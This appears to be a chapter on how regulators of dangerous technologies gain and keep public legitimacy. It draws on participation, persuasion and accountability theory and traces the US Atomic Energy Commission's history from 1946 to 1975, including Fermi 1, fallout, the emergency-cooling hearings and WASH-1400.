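# How agencies controlling dangerous technologies gain and keep public legitimacy

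## What legitimacy is, and three ways agencies seek it

Many governments have agencies that decide whether, and on what conditions, people may use technologies that could do great harm. Nuclear regulators license reactors, aviation authorities certify passenger aircraft, and in Britain a statutory body licenses research on human embryos. Since 2023 several governments have also created institutes that test the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Such an agency has legitimacy when the people affected by its decisions believe it has the right to make them, even if they dislike the result.

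Dangerous technologies make that belief unusually hard to sustain. A reactor licence depends on calculations about cracked pipes and lost coolant that few people in the host town can follow. Part of the file is secret because it describes defences against sabotage or contains the manufacturer's designs. The residents still bear the risk, and if the agency has made a mistake, they may not find out until there is an accident.

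Legitimacy matters to the agency as well as to the town. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf argues that beliefs about legitimacy give people a shared sense of duty to comply with a policy that goes against their own interests, even when they could easily evade it. Without such beliefs, a government either fails to get its way or has to rely on the police. The need for legitimacy therefore grows with the stakes, and Scharpf puts it highest where a policy interferes with life, liberty, property or deeply held moral views. Regulating reactors or embryo research takes a lot of legitimacy, whereas setting a technical standard for plugs takes very little.

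### What legitimacy is not

Trust is the expectation that an agency will be competent and honest. A driver may think the traffic police are lazy and still believe that they, not the neighbours, have the right to direct traffic. Polls usually measure trust, so they are an imperfect guide to legitimacy. Scharpf's *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) reports that average trust in the European Union fell from 57 to 33 per cent between September 2007 and the end of 2012. These figures don't distinguish any respondents who had decided that the Union had no right to govern them from those who only thought it was governing badly.

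Accepting a technology is also different from accepting the authority of those who set its rules. Enormous numbers of people took up social media platforms, which gave them cheap access to an audience. Abiri (2026) points out in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that the same public later questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Conversely, someone who would never want a reactor nearby can accept that the regulator is the proper body to decide.

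Legal authority is not enough for legitimacy either. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and barred judges from letting it determine a sentence. But the method was a trade secret, so neither the court nor the defendant could verify it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the arrangement's legitimacy as "strained", although its legality was no longer in doubt.

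Rost and Abiri use "legitimacy" in different senses. For Abiri, power is legitimate if the people governed by it believe it is rightful. Rost uses the normative sense, in which a decision is legitimate if its makers can justify it with reasons that the people bound by it can understand and could reasonably accept. Both senses are needed because a public may admire an agency that is hiding its failures, or reject one that has been careful and candid. Polls and protests are evidence of what people believed, but whether they had good reason to believe it depends on what the agency knew and what it let them find out.

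Secrecy hurts on both counts, because people who cannot see the reasons have little basis for a justified belief. For AI systems whose individual decisions nobody can fully explain, Abiri suggests stable published principles, short letters giving reasons where the consequences are serious, and a predictable route to a second review in place of full explanations. A reactor regulator could use all three without publishing the plant's security plan.

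### Input, throughput and output

Scharpf distinguishes two kinds of argument for democratic legitimacy. In arguments from input legitimacy, or government *by* the people, a decision deserves acceptance because the governed, or representatives they can remove, had a say in it. In arguments from output legitimacy, or government *for* the people, a decision deserves acceptance because it solves a common problem well. The case for independent regulators rests mainly on output legitimacy, since legislatures shield them from temporary majorities in the hope of better decisions.

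Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, gave the name "throughput legitimacy" to the quality of what happens in the "black box" between what citizens ask for and what they get. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, list its criteria as accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to organised groups.

To see how the three ways work, suppose a national regulator grants a forty-year license for a reactor beside a river town of 20,000 people.

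The input argument is that an elected parliament permitted nuclear power and created the regulator, and that voters can replace the parliament. The town may also have had a hearing, though only after the utility had bought the site. But it is hard to decide who "the people" are. Scharpf warns that not every group of people forms a political community whose majority may bind the rest. A nation that wants the electricity will outvote 20,000 residents, and the towns downstream may be in another country and have no vote.

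Throughput concerns how the regulator handled the application. The regulator might publish its safety evaluation with only the sabotage chapter removed, answer the objectors' engineer in writing, explain its decision, and disclose which of its staff used to work for the utility. It could also reach the same decision without doing any of this.

Output is whether the plant supplies power without hurting anyone. For rare disasters, it is weak evidence. Suppose a good design has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and a bad one has a one in 1,000 chance. The good plant has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through its first ten years without an accident, and the bad plant has a 99.0 per cent chance, so after ten years without one the town still has almost no evidence of which plant it has. A regulator of something like food hygiene can point to results within months, but a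 nuclear regulator has to ask for acceptance long before it has enough results to justify it.

This makes procedure more important, though not sufficient on its own. Schmidt and Wood note that scholars often treat input and output as substitutes, since good results can offset a lack of participation, and voters who chose a policy may forgive bad results. Throughput is different, because fair procedure does not make up for an accident or for shutting people out, but bad procedure can discredit everything else. If a newspaper found that the regulator had deleted a consultant's doubts about the pressure vessel, the town would have reason to doubt the plant's clean record too, because it knows that record largely through the regulator. Researchers have run experiments on the siting of nuclear waste to test how far fair treatment reconciles people to decisions that go against them.

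Schmidt is more hopeful about combining them, arguing that improving one kind of legitimacy can strengthen the others. But the criteria within throughput legitimacy can still conflict. Schmidt and Wood observe that an agency that invites "stakeholders" to take part may mostly attract business, and that tighter formal accountability may come without wider inclusion.

Scharpf adds that an agency's independence rests on ordinary legislation, so a legislature can take it back if the agency stays in conflict with what majorities strongly want. The US Congress did roughly that in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission.

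### Participation

Agencies seek legitimacy in three main ways: letting outsiders take part, trying to persuade them, and answering to someone for what they have done. Participation is the vaguest of the three, since it can mean anything from submitting a comment to holding a veto.

The standard tool for distinguishing types of participation comes from Sherry Arnstein, a former chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defined participation as citizen power and ranked its forms by how much power citizens had over the result. The table uses her examples from urban and anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s.

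| Rung | What citizens get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of policy and management | A Harlem board ran a metal foundry and planned supermarkets |
| 7. Delegated power | A majority of seats, or a veto | A New Haven neighbourhood corporation held 11 of 21 seats and prepared the whole plan |
| 6. Partnership | A negotiated share in decisions | A Philadelphia residents' council held 5 of 11 seats and could hold up plans until officials settled its objections |
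| 5. Placation | Advice, while officials keep the decision | A few hand-picked poor residents sat on boards that others controlled |
| 4. Consultation | A chance to state their views | Officials in New Haven asked 300 residents to raise their hands for a health clinic |
| 3. Informing | One-way information | An official in Providence met a complaint about unequal playgrounds with technical talk of costs |
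| 2. Therapy | Treatment of their supposed defects | A board offered child-care sessions to a father whose baby had died after a hospital sent it home |
| 1. Manipulation | A seat on a committee that serves as publicity | Officials used urban renewal committees to "educate" their members |

Arnstein called rungs 1 and 2 non-participation, rungs 3 to 5 tokenism, and rungs 6 to 8 citizen power. The break between rungs 5 and 6 roughly separates advisory participation, which informs a decision that others make, from binding participation, which can stop or settle the decision. Arnstein thought participation below rung 6 easily becomes an "empty ritual" that lets officials claim they considered all sides.

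She found that only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the city to negotiate. No Model City reached the top rung, because federal law left final approval with the elected city council. An agency that licenses reactors is in a similar position, since it usually cannot hand over a decision that a statute requires it to make.

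Arnstein admitted that the ladder simplifies. Neither citizens nor officials all think alike, and a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs. She also listed objections to community control, including that it costs more, splits up public services, and gives local opportunists a chance to take advantage. These objections have more force for a hazardous technology than for a playground. The ladder measures who holds power, and a high rung does not guarantee a safe or fair decision. For example, a town with a veto over a waste store may leave the waste in another town that has no veto. The ladder is still useful for checking an agency's claims. When a regulator reports that it "engaged the public", one can ask which rung it means and whether the public could still have changed the decision.

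### Persuasion

In our river town, the regulator would probably first respond to opposition with a leaflet. It might compare the dose at the plant fence with the dose from a long flight, on the assumption that people who knew the figures would stop objecting. Scholars call this assumption the deficit model, because it traces opposition to a lack of knowledge. *Let's be Clear About Science Education and Engagement* (Smallman and Lock, 2013) describes it as the idea that more knowledge about science will reduce scepticism. The paper replies to Hannah Baker, who accepted that academics had largely discredited the simple model but warned against concluding that ignorance does not matter. She has a point, because some fears do rest on plain errors, and an agency shows people no respect by leaving those errors uncorrected.

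The sociologist Brian Wynne made the best-known criticism of the model. By 2006, after a decade of failures in British scientific advice, institutions had announced that they would stop lecturing the public and hold a two-way dialogue instead. Wynne (2006) argued in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* that they kept reinventing the deficit explanation of mistrust while claiming to have abandoned it. They discussed the public's attitudes at length but not their own conduct and culture, which might have helped to cause the mistrust.

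Suppose the residents object because the utility concealed a leak ten years ago and the regulator took its word. The leaflet about radiation doses would not address that objection, even if it were accurate. Neither would a well-run citizens' workshop whose organisers put radiation on the agenda but not the leak. Wynne even calls it futile to try to manufacture trust as a means to an end, through dialogue or any other method.

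That last step seems too strong as a prediction, since publicity sometimes works, at least for a while. Wynne's more useful claim is that an agency that assumes the public is ignorant will not find out that its own record is the problem. A practical test for any persuasion campaign is therefore whether the agency was prepared to hear that it was at fault and to change something as a result.

### Accountability

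The leaflet fails in another way too. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, insists that giving an account is more than propaganda or general information for the public. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning some particular person or body to which the actor has to answer. It has three parts:

- **Information.** The actor must tell the forum what it did and justify it.
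- **Debate.** The forum can question the actor and challenge the answers.
- **Judgment.** The forum can pass a verdict, and the actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and may be imposed by a body other than the one that hears the account. For example, an ombudsman who can only expose a failure may be effective if parliament acts on the report.

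Neither transparency nor participation meets this definition of accountability, though agencies often present them as such. A regulator can put ten thousand pages online without any particular body having a duty to read them and ask questions. Participation informs a decision before it is made, whereas an agency accounts for its conduct afterwards. Accountability can extend to secret files, because the definition requires a forum but not a public audience. A committee with security clearance could question the reactor regulator about the sabotage chapter behind closed doors. The public would then have to rely on the committee, so the committee's independence would matter a great deal.

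A regulator typically faces several forums at once, which Bovens sorts into political, legal, administrative, professional and social ones. For our regulator these might be a parliamentary committee, the courts, the national audit office, the engineering profession and a residents' association. Each applies its own standards, so the regulator can satisfy the auditors while outraging the residents. Forums, in turn, face the "problem of many hands". If a weld fails, the designer, the inspector, the reviewer and the committee that signed the licence all contributed, so it is hard to say who should answer for it.

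An agency can be strict with an industry and answer to hardly anyone itself, so an assessment of accountability also has to specify whose conduct is under review. Rost applies the three-part test to the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles medical devices that use AI, and rates accountability there as "strong". The evidence includes a public database of adverse events, advisory committees, and the agency's power to order recalls. Most of that holds *manufacturers* to account, with the FDA as the forum. Only congressional oversight, among the items on Rost's list, directly concerns whether anybody can hold the FDA itself to account.

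### How authority grows and how it drains away

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of how the FDA built its authority, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that an agency's power rests heavily on its reputation among several audiences, including legislators, courts, companies, doctors, patients and the press. These audiences judge different things, such as whether the agency gets results, has expertise, follows proper procedure and protects people. A good reputation makes companies comply without resisting and politicians reluctant to interfere.

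His central example is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe malformations in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Under the law at the time, a new drug could go on sale after sixty days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, found the safety data inadequate and repeatedly returned the application as incomplete, without ever formally rejecting it, while the company complained to her superiors. The company withdrew the application in March 1962, after evidence of the harm had emerged in Europe. That summer the newspapers made Kelsey a national hero, and in October Congress passed a law that required companies to prove a drug effective and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

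The episode gave the FDA both a reputation and new legal powers. It also shows that an agency's reputation can match its performance only loosely. The public remembered Kelsey's refusal, but while she was holding up the application, the company had given the drug to more than a thousand American doctors for supposed trials, and the agency had little control over this.

For *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic asked 103 students how much each of 45 imagined news items would raise or lower their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. Bad news lowered their trust much more than good news raised it. He suggested several reasons. Accidents and lies are definite events, while safe operation usually isn't. People also find sources of bad news more credible, and those who already distrust an agency avoid it or interpret its later actions in the worst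 light. The only good news that had a large effect was a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. Such a board ranks well above tokenism on Arnstein's ladder because its decisions are binding.

The study tested students' reactions to invented headlines, so its results may not hold for people who live beside a plant, and it did not track anyone's trust over time. Still, the asymmetry fits the reactor licence calculation, in which one accident is far stronger evidence than ten years without one. It also helps explain why thalidomide benefited the FDA so much. The public rarely sees the disasters a regulator prevents, but the birth defects in Europe showed Americans what the agency had spared them.

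### Four questions for each case

The history of each agency in the following sections answers the same four questions:

1. Who had a say in the decision, and could they change or stop it?
2. What did the agency tell people, and how did that compare with what it knew?
3. Who could call the agency to account, and with what consequences?
4. What happened to the agency's authority afterwards?

Authority here means both an agency's legal powers and people's willingness to go along with it. Statutes and budgets clearly record those powers. Evidence of people's willingness is patchier and comes from polls, lawsuits, local votes and occasional blockades.

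## The US Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 to 1975

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began by making atomic bombs. Congress created it in August 1946, and at the end of that year it took over the factories and laboratories of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that had built the first atomic weapons. In 1954 Congress made it the safety regulator of a new civilian nuclear industry and also told it to help that industry grow. By the time the AEC closed in January 1975, its critics included some of its own engineers, a federal appeals court and members of the congressional committee that had long protected it.

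### The 1946 Act

Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, describe the fight over the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as largely about whether soldiers or civilians would run the new agency. The civilians won, and the president appointed five commissioners with the Senate's approval. But the civilians made concessions, including a military committee with its own channel to the president.

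The Act also gave the government a monopoly by barring companies from owning fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that sustain a chain reaction) or plants for making it. In a July 1948 statement, President Truman defended this restriction as necessary until people understood the technology better and had devised safeguards (Truman Library, 1948). Companies and universities still did most of the work, under contract. According to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), the AEC had about 6,700 employees in 1952, and its contractors had about 135,000.

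Information about the technology was secret by default. The Act classed information about weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use to generate power as "restricted data", which stayed secret until the AEC decided to release it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes such information as "born secret". A scientist's new finding could therefore be secret before any official had reviewed it.

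Congress oversaw the AEC through a single body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and every bill on atomic energy went through it. In Bovens's terms it was a powerful forum, since it could demand information, question the commissioners and change the law. But no other committee in Congress rivalled it, and most of its members wanted more reactors, sooner. Such a forum can punish an agency for being too cautious as readily as for being reckless. The committee's staff also had close ties to the AEC. James Ramey, for example, was an AEC lawyer, then the committee's staff director, and later an AEC commissioner.

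### Lilienthal's case for public education

The AEC's first chairman, David Lilienthal, had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. He argued that people without the essential facts about atomic energy could not act wisely or democratically. The Iowa Department of Public Instruction's *Scientific and Social Aspects of Atomic Energy* (1952), a source book for colleges, printed this remark at the front. The State of Iowa also published a letter in which Lilienthal called its programme of atomic education one of the most imaginative in the country.

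Lilienthal also thought ignorance caused fear. In a 1950 lecture to about 1,800 people, he complained that Americans heard the word "atom" and thought only of the bomb (*Lilienthal Calls for Optimism, Hits Fear in Speech on Atomic Energy*, The Harvard Crimson).

But Lilienthal could only teach what the law let him disclose. He could explain fission or the medical uses of isotopes, but not how many bombs the country had. In autumn 1949, he and the AEC's scientific advisers secretly opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The public learned of the debate mainly because a senator accidentally revealed it on television that November. In January 1950, Truman announced his decision to go ahead. The public had no part in the most important atomic decision of the decade. Lilienthal's teaching amounted to "informing" on Arnstein's ladder, but it left out the most useful information.

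Some of the secrecy had good reasons behind it, since the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb and had spies in the Manhattan Project, though it had its own bomb by 1949 anyway. Meanwhile, according to Issues in Science and Technology, the FBI and a congressional committee used selective leaks to pursue members of a scientists' federation that had lobbied for civilian control, and officials often cited security to refuse the scientists' lawyers access to relevant information.

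### The 1954 Act and the dual mandate

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build and own reactors under AEC licences. It gave the AEC a dual mandate to encourage nuclear power and protect the public from it. The agency was also responsible for nuclear weapons. Walker counts regulation as one of three statutory functions and says the AEC devoted most of its attention and money to weapons and the promotion of nuclear power.

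There were serious arguments for having the AEC both promote and regulate nuclear power. In 1956 the AEC's general counsel, William Mitchell, and its licensing chief, Harold Price, argued that few people in the country understood reactors and that a separate regulator would struggle to recruit them. Regulators inside the AEC could easily consult the engineers designing the reactors. Mitchell and Price also thought one body should weigh the hazards against the benefits and answer for the result. David Toll, a lawyer who studied the question for the Joint Committee, leaned towards more openness but agreed it was probably too early for a separate agency. The AEC also had a self-interested reason to care about safety, because a bad accident could end the industry.

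What this case left out was how the arrangement would look to someone who doubted a particular decision.

### Fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the zone that ships had been told to avoid. The boat's twenty-three crewmen fell ill, and one died in September. Lewis Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, told reporters that the boat must have been well inside the danger zone and that the islanders seemed well and happy. The AEC did not publish an account of how far the fallout had spread until February 1955.

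Over the next few years the argument shifted to the much smaller doses that tests were giving everyone. The AEC compared these with natural background radiation and called the risk to any individual very small. Geneticists replied that even a tiny risk adds up across a population. Both claims could be true, since a one in a million chance of a fatal cancer is negligible to one person but means about 170 deaths among 170 million Americans. The AEC's comparison did not settle whether anyone had the right to impose those deaths, or who should decide.

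At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), Spencer Weart, a historian of nuclear fear, said that the government's secretive, "Father knows best" attitude had backfired and that outrage over fallout had led to widespread distrust of the AEC. The agency built and tested the weapons while also telling people that the tests were safe, a conflict of interest that had little to do with electricity. In 1959 President Eisenhower gave the job of advising on radiation standards to a new Federal Radiation Council, so the AEC lost some of its authority well before there was much opposition to power reactors.

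### The Fermi 1 permit

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The plant, later named Fermi 1, was a fast breeder, which turns ordinary uranium into plutonium at least as fast as it uses up its fuel. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The nearest thing to a prototype was a tiny experimental reactor in Idaho, whose core had partly melted during a test two months earlier.

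The AEC took advice on such plants from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a part-time panel of outside experts. In June 1956 the panel wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It also doubted that the companies could settle the open questions on their schedule. One member, the Harvard engineer Harvey Brooks, added that new technologies always bring surprises, often over "matters of apparently trivial detail", and that a prototype was the best way to find them.

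The panel's letter was confidential. Strauss then told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the ground-breaking on 8 August, though the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant a permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read out the panel's conclusions. When Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, asked for the full letter, the AEC sent it but asked him to keep it confidential, and he returned it. The governor of Michigan asked for a copy too, and the AEC refused.

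On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for the permit, with Murray opposed. They declined his request to mention the split in the press release. They did stress that the permit was conditional, because the company would have to resolve the safety questions before getting the second licence it needed to operate the plant.

The decision was easier to defend than the way the AEC handled it. The panel's chairman, Rogers McCullough, privately told his colleagues that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice, since it had tied the project to more research. The governor's own study group found the conditions adequate. The critics were also not impartial, since many Democrats and union leaders wanted the government to build the reactors, and Anderson and Strauss loathed each other. But the AEC's best defence was the detailed exchange between its staff and the panel, which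 it could hardly use while insisting that it was privileged.

Three unions petitioned against the permit and got a hearing, but construction continued while they argued. An appeals court sided with them, but in 1961 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held that the AEC could wait until the operating licence to make its definitive safety finding. Justice William Douglas dissented, writing that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The government's chief advocate, Archibald Cox, acknowledged that the law gave courts no power to second-guess the AEC on safety, so nobody else could correct its mistakes.

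Mazuzan and Walker think the AEC won the case but damaged its credibility. It also lost control of its procedures. Anderson wanted the panel's reports published and a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC's staff objected that publication would make experts less candid and that mandatory hearings would cause delays. Commissioner Harold Vance came to see a problem with withholding the reports, telling his colleagues that it would leave the public to "rely solely on the AEC". In 1957 Congress wrote the panel into law and required both publication and hearings.

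The same law that gave residents near a reactor a right to be heard, the Price-Anderson Act, also limited what they could claim after an accident. It provided up to $500 million of government cover on top of private insurance and capped liability at the total. WASH-740, a study for the AEC that year, had estimated that a very bad accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, so the cap would have removed most of any claim residents might have had after a catastrophe.

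Fermi 1 began operating in 1963. Three years later it had the kind of surprise Brooks had described. A piece of metal lining, which the designers had added late as a safety measure, came loose and blocked the flow of sodium. Part of the core melted, but nobody was hurt.

### "Trust the experts"

Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC, told the National Academies workshop that the industry and its regulators had tried three strategies for gaining trust. They used "trust the experts" from the 1950s to about 1970, "trust the numbers" from 1970 to 1979, and, after the Three Mile Island accident, "earning trust" by running plants safely.

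In the first period, the AEC ran one-way education campaigns that told people reactor designs prevented most accidents and contained the rest. Officials and companies even came to welcome public hearings because, in line with the deficit model, they expected more information to reassure people. But Wellock said that members of the public often felt muzzled at the hearings, and that the companies resented debating technical matters with unqualified outsiders. The hearings were only advisory, though they sometimes revealed real safety problems.

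The strategy depended on experts being able to say that the public was safe, which became harder as reactors grew larger. A reactor's core stays hot after the chain reaction stops because the radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the safety panel, reviewing two big plants in 1966, realised that a melting core might burn through the steel vessel and then breach the containment building, which was meant to be the last barrier. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory, saw that experts could no longer argue that the worst accident would release nothing and would have to argue instead that a disaster was possible but too unlikely to worry about.

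The AEC was already withholding alarming figures. In 1964 the Joint Committee had asked for an update of WASH-740, and the new estimates of harm were higher, with perhaps 45,000 deaths in the worst case. A consulting firm sought a reassuring probability but, with very little data, could conclude only that a major accident should happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that would allow two a year. Another method put the odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. The regulatory staff rightly considered both estimates useless. The AEC published none of these figures and refused to give the update to opponents who asked for it.

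It also became difficult to say who the experts were. From 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at the AEC's own Livermore laboratory, argued in articles, books and licensing hearings that radiation released by reactors in normal operation would cause cancers and genetic damage. In 1971 the AEC proposed stricter limits on those releases, which *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) calls a retreat. The change suggested that the public had been wise not to leave the matter to the AEC, although it did not prove Gofman and Tamplin right about the size of the danger.

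### Calvert Cliffs

A nuclear plant needs about 50 per cent more cooling water than a coal or oil plant of the same capacity, and it returns that water warm to the river or bay. For years the AEC held that it had no authority over this "thermal pollution", because its governing law covered only radiation. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in January 1970, then required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions.

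The AEC applied the National Environmental Policy Act narrowly. Its licensing boards did not have to consider environmental questions unless someone at the hearing raised them, and they had to accept other agencies' certificates on matters such as water quality. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay sued. In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington said the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made a mockery of the Act, and ruled that the agency had to weigh the environmental costs itself at every important stage, whether or not anybody objected.

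The Supreme Court had deferred to the AEC ten years earlier, but Congress had since given judges a duty they could enforce, which was to check whether the agency had really considered what the law told it to consider. The appeals court could do this without claiming to know more about reactors than the AEC did. That made the courts a forum in Bovens's full sense. The AEC had to produce its reasons and defend them against an opposing lawyer, and if it lost, it had to redo the work while companies waited for their licences. A local group could start the process without persuading the Joint Committee.

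The new chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal. In October 1971 he told industry leaders not to expect the AEC to fight their political and commercial battles, and said its job was to act as a referee serving the public interest. He was trying to give up the promotional half of the AEC's dual mandate without waiting for Congress.

### The emergency-cooling hearings

Because the containment might not hold a melted core, safety now depended heavily on preventing the core from melting. The standard worst-case scenario was a break in the largest coolant pipe. *Book Review*, an online review of Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, explains that the core has to stay covered with water even after shutdown, so an emergency system would pump in water from a large tank.

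The AEC had never tested an emergency cooling system on a full-sized reactor. In 1970 and 1971 its contractors in Idaho tested one on a small model, and most of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The AEC answered that the model differed too much from a real plant for the results to prove anything. That may have been correct, but then a successful test would not have proved much either.

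In January 1972 the AEC opened hearings in Bethesda, Maryland, on standards for reactors' emergency cooling systems. The opponents represented a coalition of sixty citizen groups, according to Time. They cross-examined engineers from the AEC and its laboratories, several of whom shared their doubts, and accused the agency of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with it. The transcript ran to more than 20,000 pages.

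The hearings worked better than most forms of public participation. The final rule, issued in December 1973, lowered the maximum temperature that the fuel's metal casing could reach in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and required more cautious calculations. But the hearings also did the agency lasting harm, because they revealed a long internal argument that it had hidden by sounding confident in public. Wellock writes that the AEC came across as a zealous promoter without a commitment to safety, and that even members of the Joint Committee now talked of breaking it up.

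### "Trust the numbers"

The AEC hoped to regain public trust by measuring the risk. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed comparing the risks and benefits of all technologies on a common scale. Nuclear power ranked as safer than almost anything else on that scale. In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the chance and consequences of a serious reactor accident. His Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, employed nearly sixty people and cost several million dollars.

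There were no past disasters to count, so the team calculated the probability of one from the failure rates of parts. It used fault trees, which trace a failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Bell Laboratories had illustrated the idea with a household water heater. The tank bursts if the pressure relief valve sticks and a broken thermometer, controller or gas valve keeps the burner from shutting off. To use invented numbers, if each of these four parts has a one in 100 chance of being broken when needed, the chance that at least one of the three burner parts is broken is about three in 100. Multiplying that by one in 100 for the relief valve gives about a three in 10,000 chance of a burst tank.

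Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If hard water can clog the relief valve and the gas valve together, the real chance could be many times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can happen in a reactor in many ways. For example, a fire can burn through the cables of both the main system and its backup.

Rasmussen's team combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts with a mishap such as a broken pipe and traces what could happen next, splitting at each safety system into one branch where the system works and another where it fails. The fault trees supplied the probabilities for the branches. For each path that ended in a release of radioactivity, the team estimated how many people would be exposed and how many would die.

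The AEC's leaders were fairly open about the result they wanted. Its general manager thought the study would "bury WASH-740". Ramey, now a commissioner, feared the opposite and said, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He changed his mind in May 1973, after Rasmussen's rough early estimate put the chance of a core-melt accident with serious health effects at one in a million. Ramey had also pressed for a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones, which grew into the executive summary. It put an American's yearly chance of dying in a car accident at one in 4,000, and in an accident at any of 100 reactors at one in five billion. It also estimated that a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor that did the same.

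These comparisons were misleading. The car figure came from counting deaths, while the reactor figure came from a long calculation with many uncertain inputs. The reactor figure also included only deaths soon after an accident and left out the cancers that would appear years later.

After years of criticism of the study, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the group supported the study's method and called for its wider use, but found that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group could not tell whether the risk estimates were too high or too low. It also found that the study's summary described the contents poorly and that people had misused the summary to argue that reactor risks were acceptable. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

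Yet the study was valuable as engineering, largely because it contradicted what its sponsors believed. The 1974 draft put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, while officials had been talking of one in a million. With 1,000 reactors, that meant an accident every seventeen years instead of every thousand. The study found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures were a much greater danger than the giant pipe break that had dominated the hearings. An agency looking mainly for its own mistakes might have given that finding more prominence. The AEC had wanted a number that would end the argument, but people who already doubted the agency had no reason to trust its calculations.

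### Why Congress split the agency

The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 gave the AEC's regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its research, promotional and weapons work to a new Energy Research and Development Administration. The change took effect in January 1975.

Distrust was only one of the reasons for splitting the AEC. The 1973 oil embargo had made energy urgent, and the White House wanted a single agency to absorb the AEC's laboratories and develop every energy source. Other congressional committees were challenging the Joint Committee's monopoly. Critics of nuclear power wanted a regulator with no stake in the industry, and many supporters had concluded that the industry needed a regulator people would believe. The split passed because it suited almost everyone, so it is poor evidence of what the public thought of the AEC.

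### Did the dual mandate destroy the AEC's legitimacy?

The usual explanation for the AEC's loss of public trust is that nobody could trust an agency that promoted the technology it regulated. The Fermi 1 reactor and the emergency core cooling hearings both fit this explanation. In each case, the AEC had a programme to protect and kept its experts' doubts from the people who would bear the risk.

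The timing fits the conflict-of-interest explanation less well. The AEC had its dual mandate from 1954, but nuclear power met little organised opposition until the late 1960s. The explanation also suits the NRC, whose existence rests on it, and NRC historians wrote much of the detailed history. They had free access to the AEC's records and criticised the AEC harshly, but blaming the conflict of interest is still the most comfortable conclusion for the NRC, which does not have that conflict.

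Secrecy also fits the dates poorly, since it was tightest when the AEC was most trusted. Being found out hurt the agency, first over the safety panel's letter and later over the unpublished update of WASH-740, which it released in 1973 only after a lawyer threatened to sue. Larger reactors fit the dates much better. They forced the AEC to withdraw its strongest assurance, and utilities were ordering so many that far more people could expect to live near one. But size alone does not explain why so many people disbelieved what the AEC told them about the new danger.

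Trust in government as a whole also fell. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, the share of people who trusted Washington to do what is right at least most of the time dropped from 77 per cent in 1964 to 36 per cent in 1974. The AEC would probably have lost public trust in those years however well it behaved. But Congress was still willing to give regulators new powers. It gave them to the Environmental Protection Agency, founded in 1970, which had no industry to promote and soon pressed the AEC to justify its claims about accidents.

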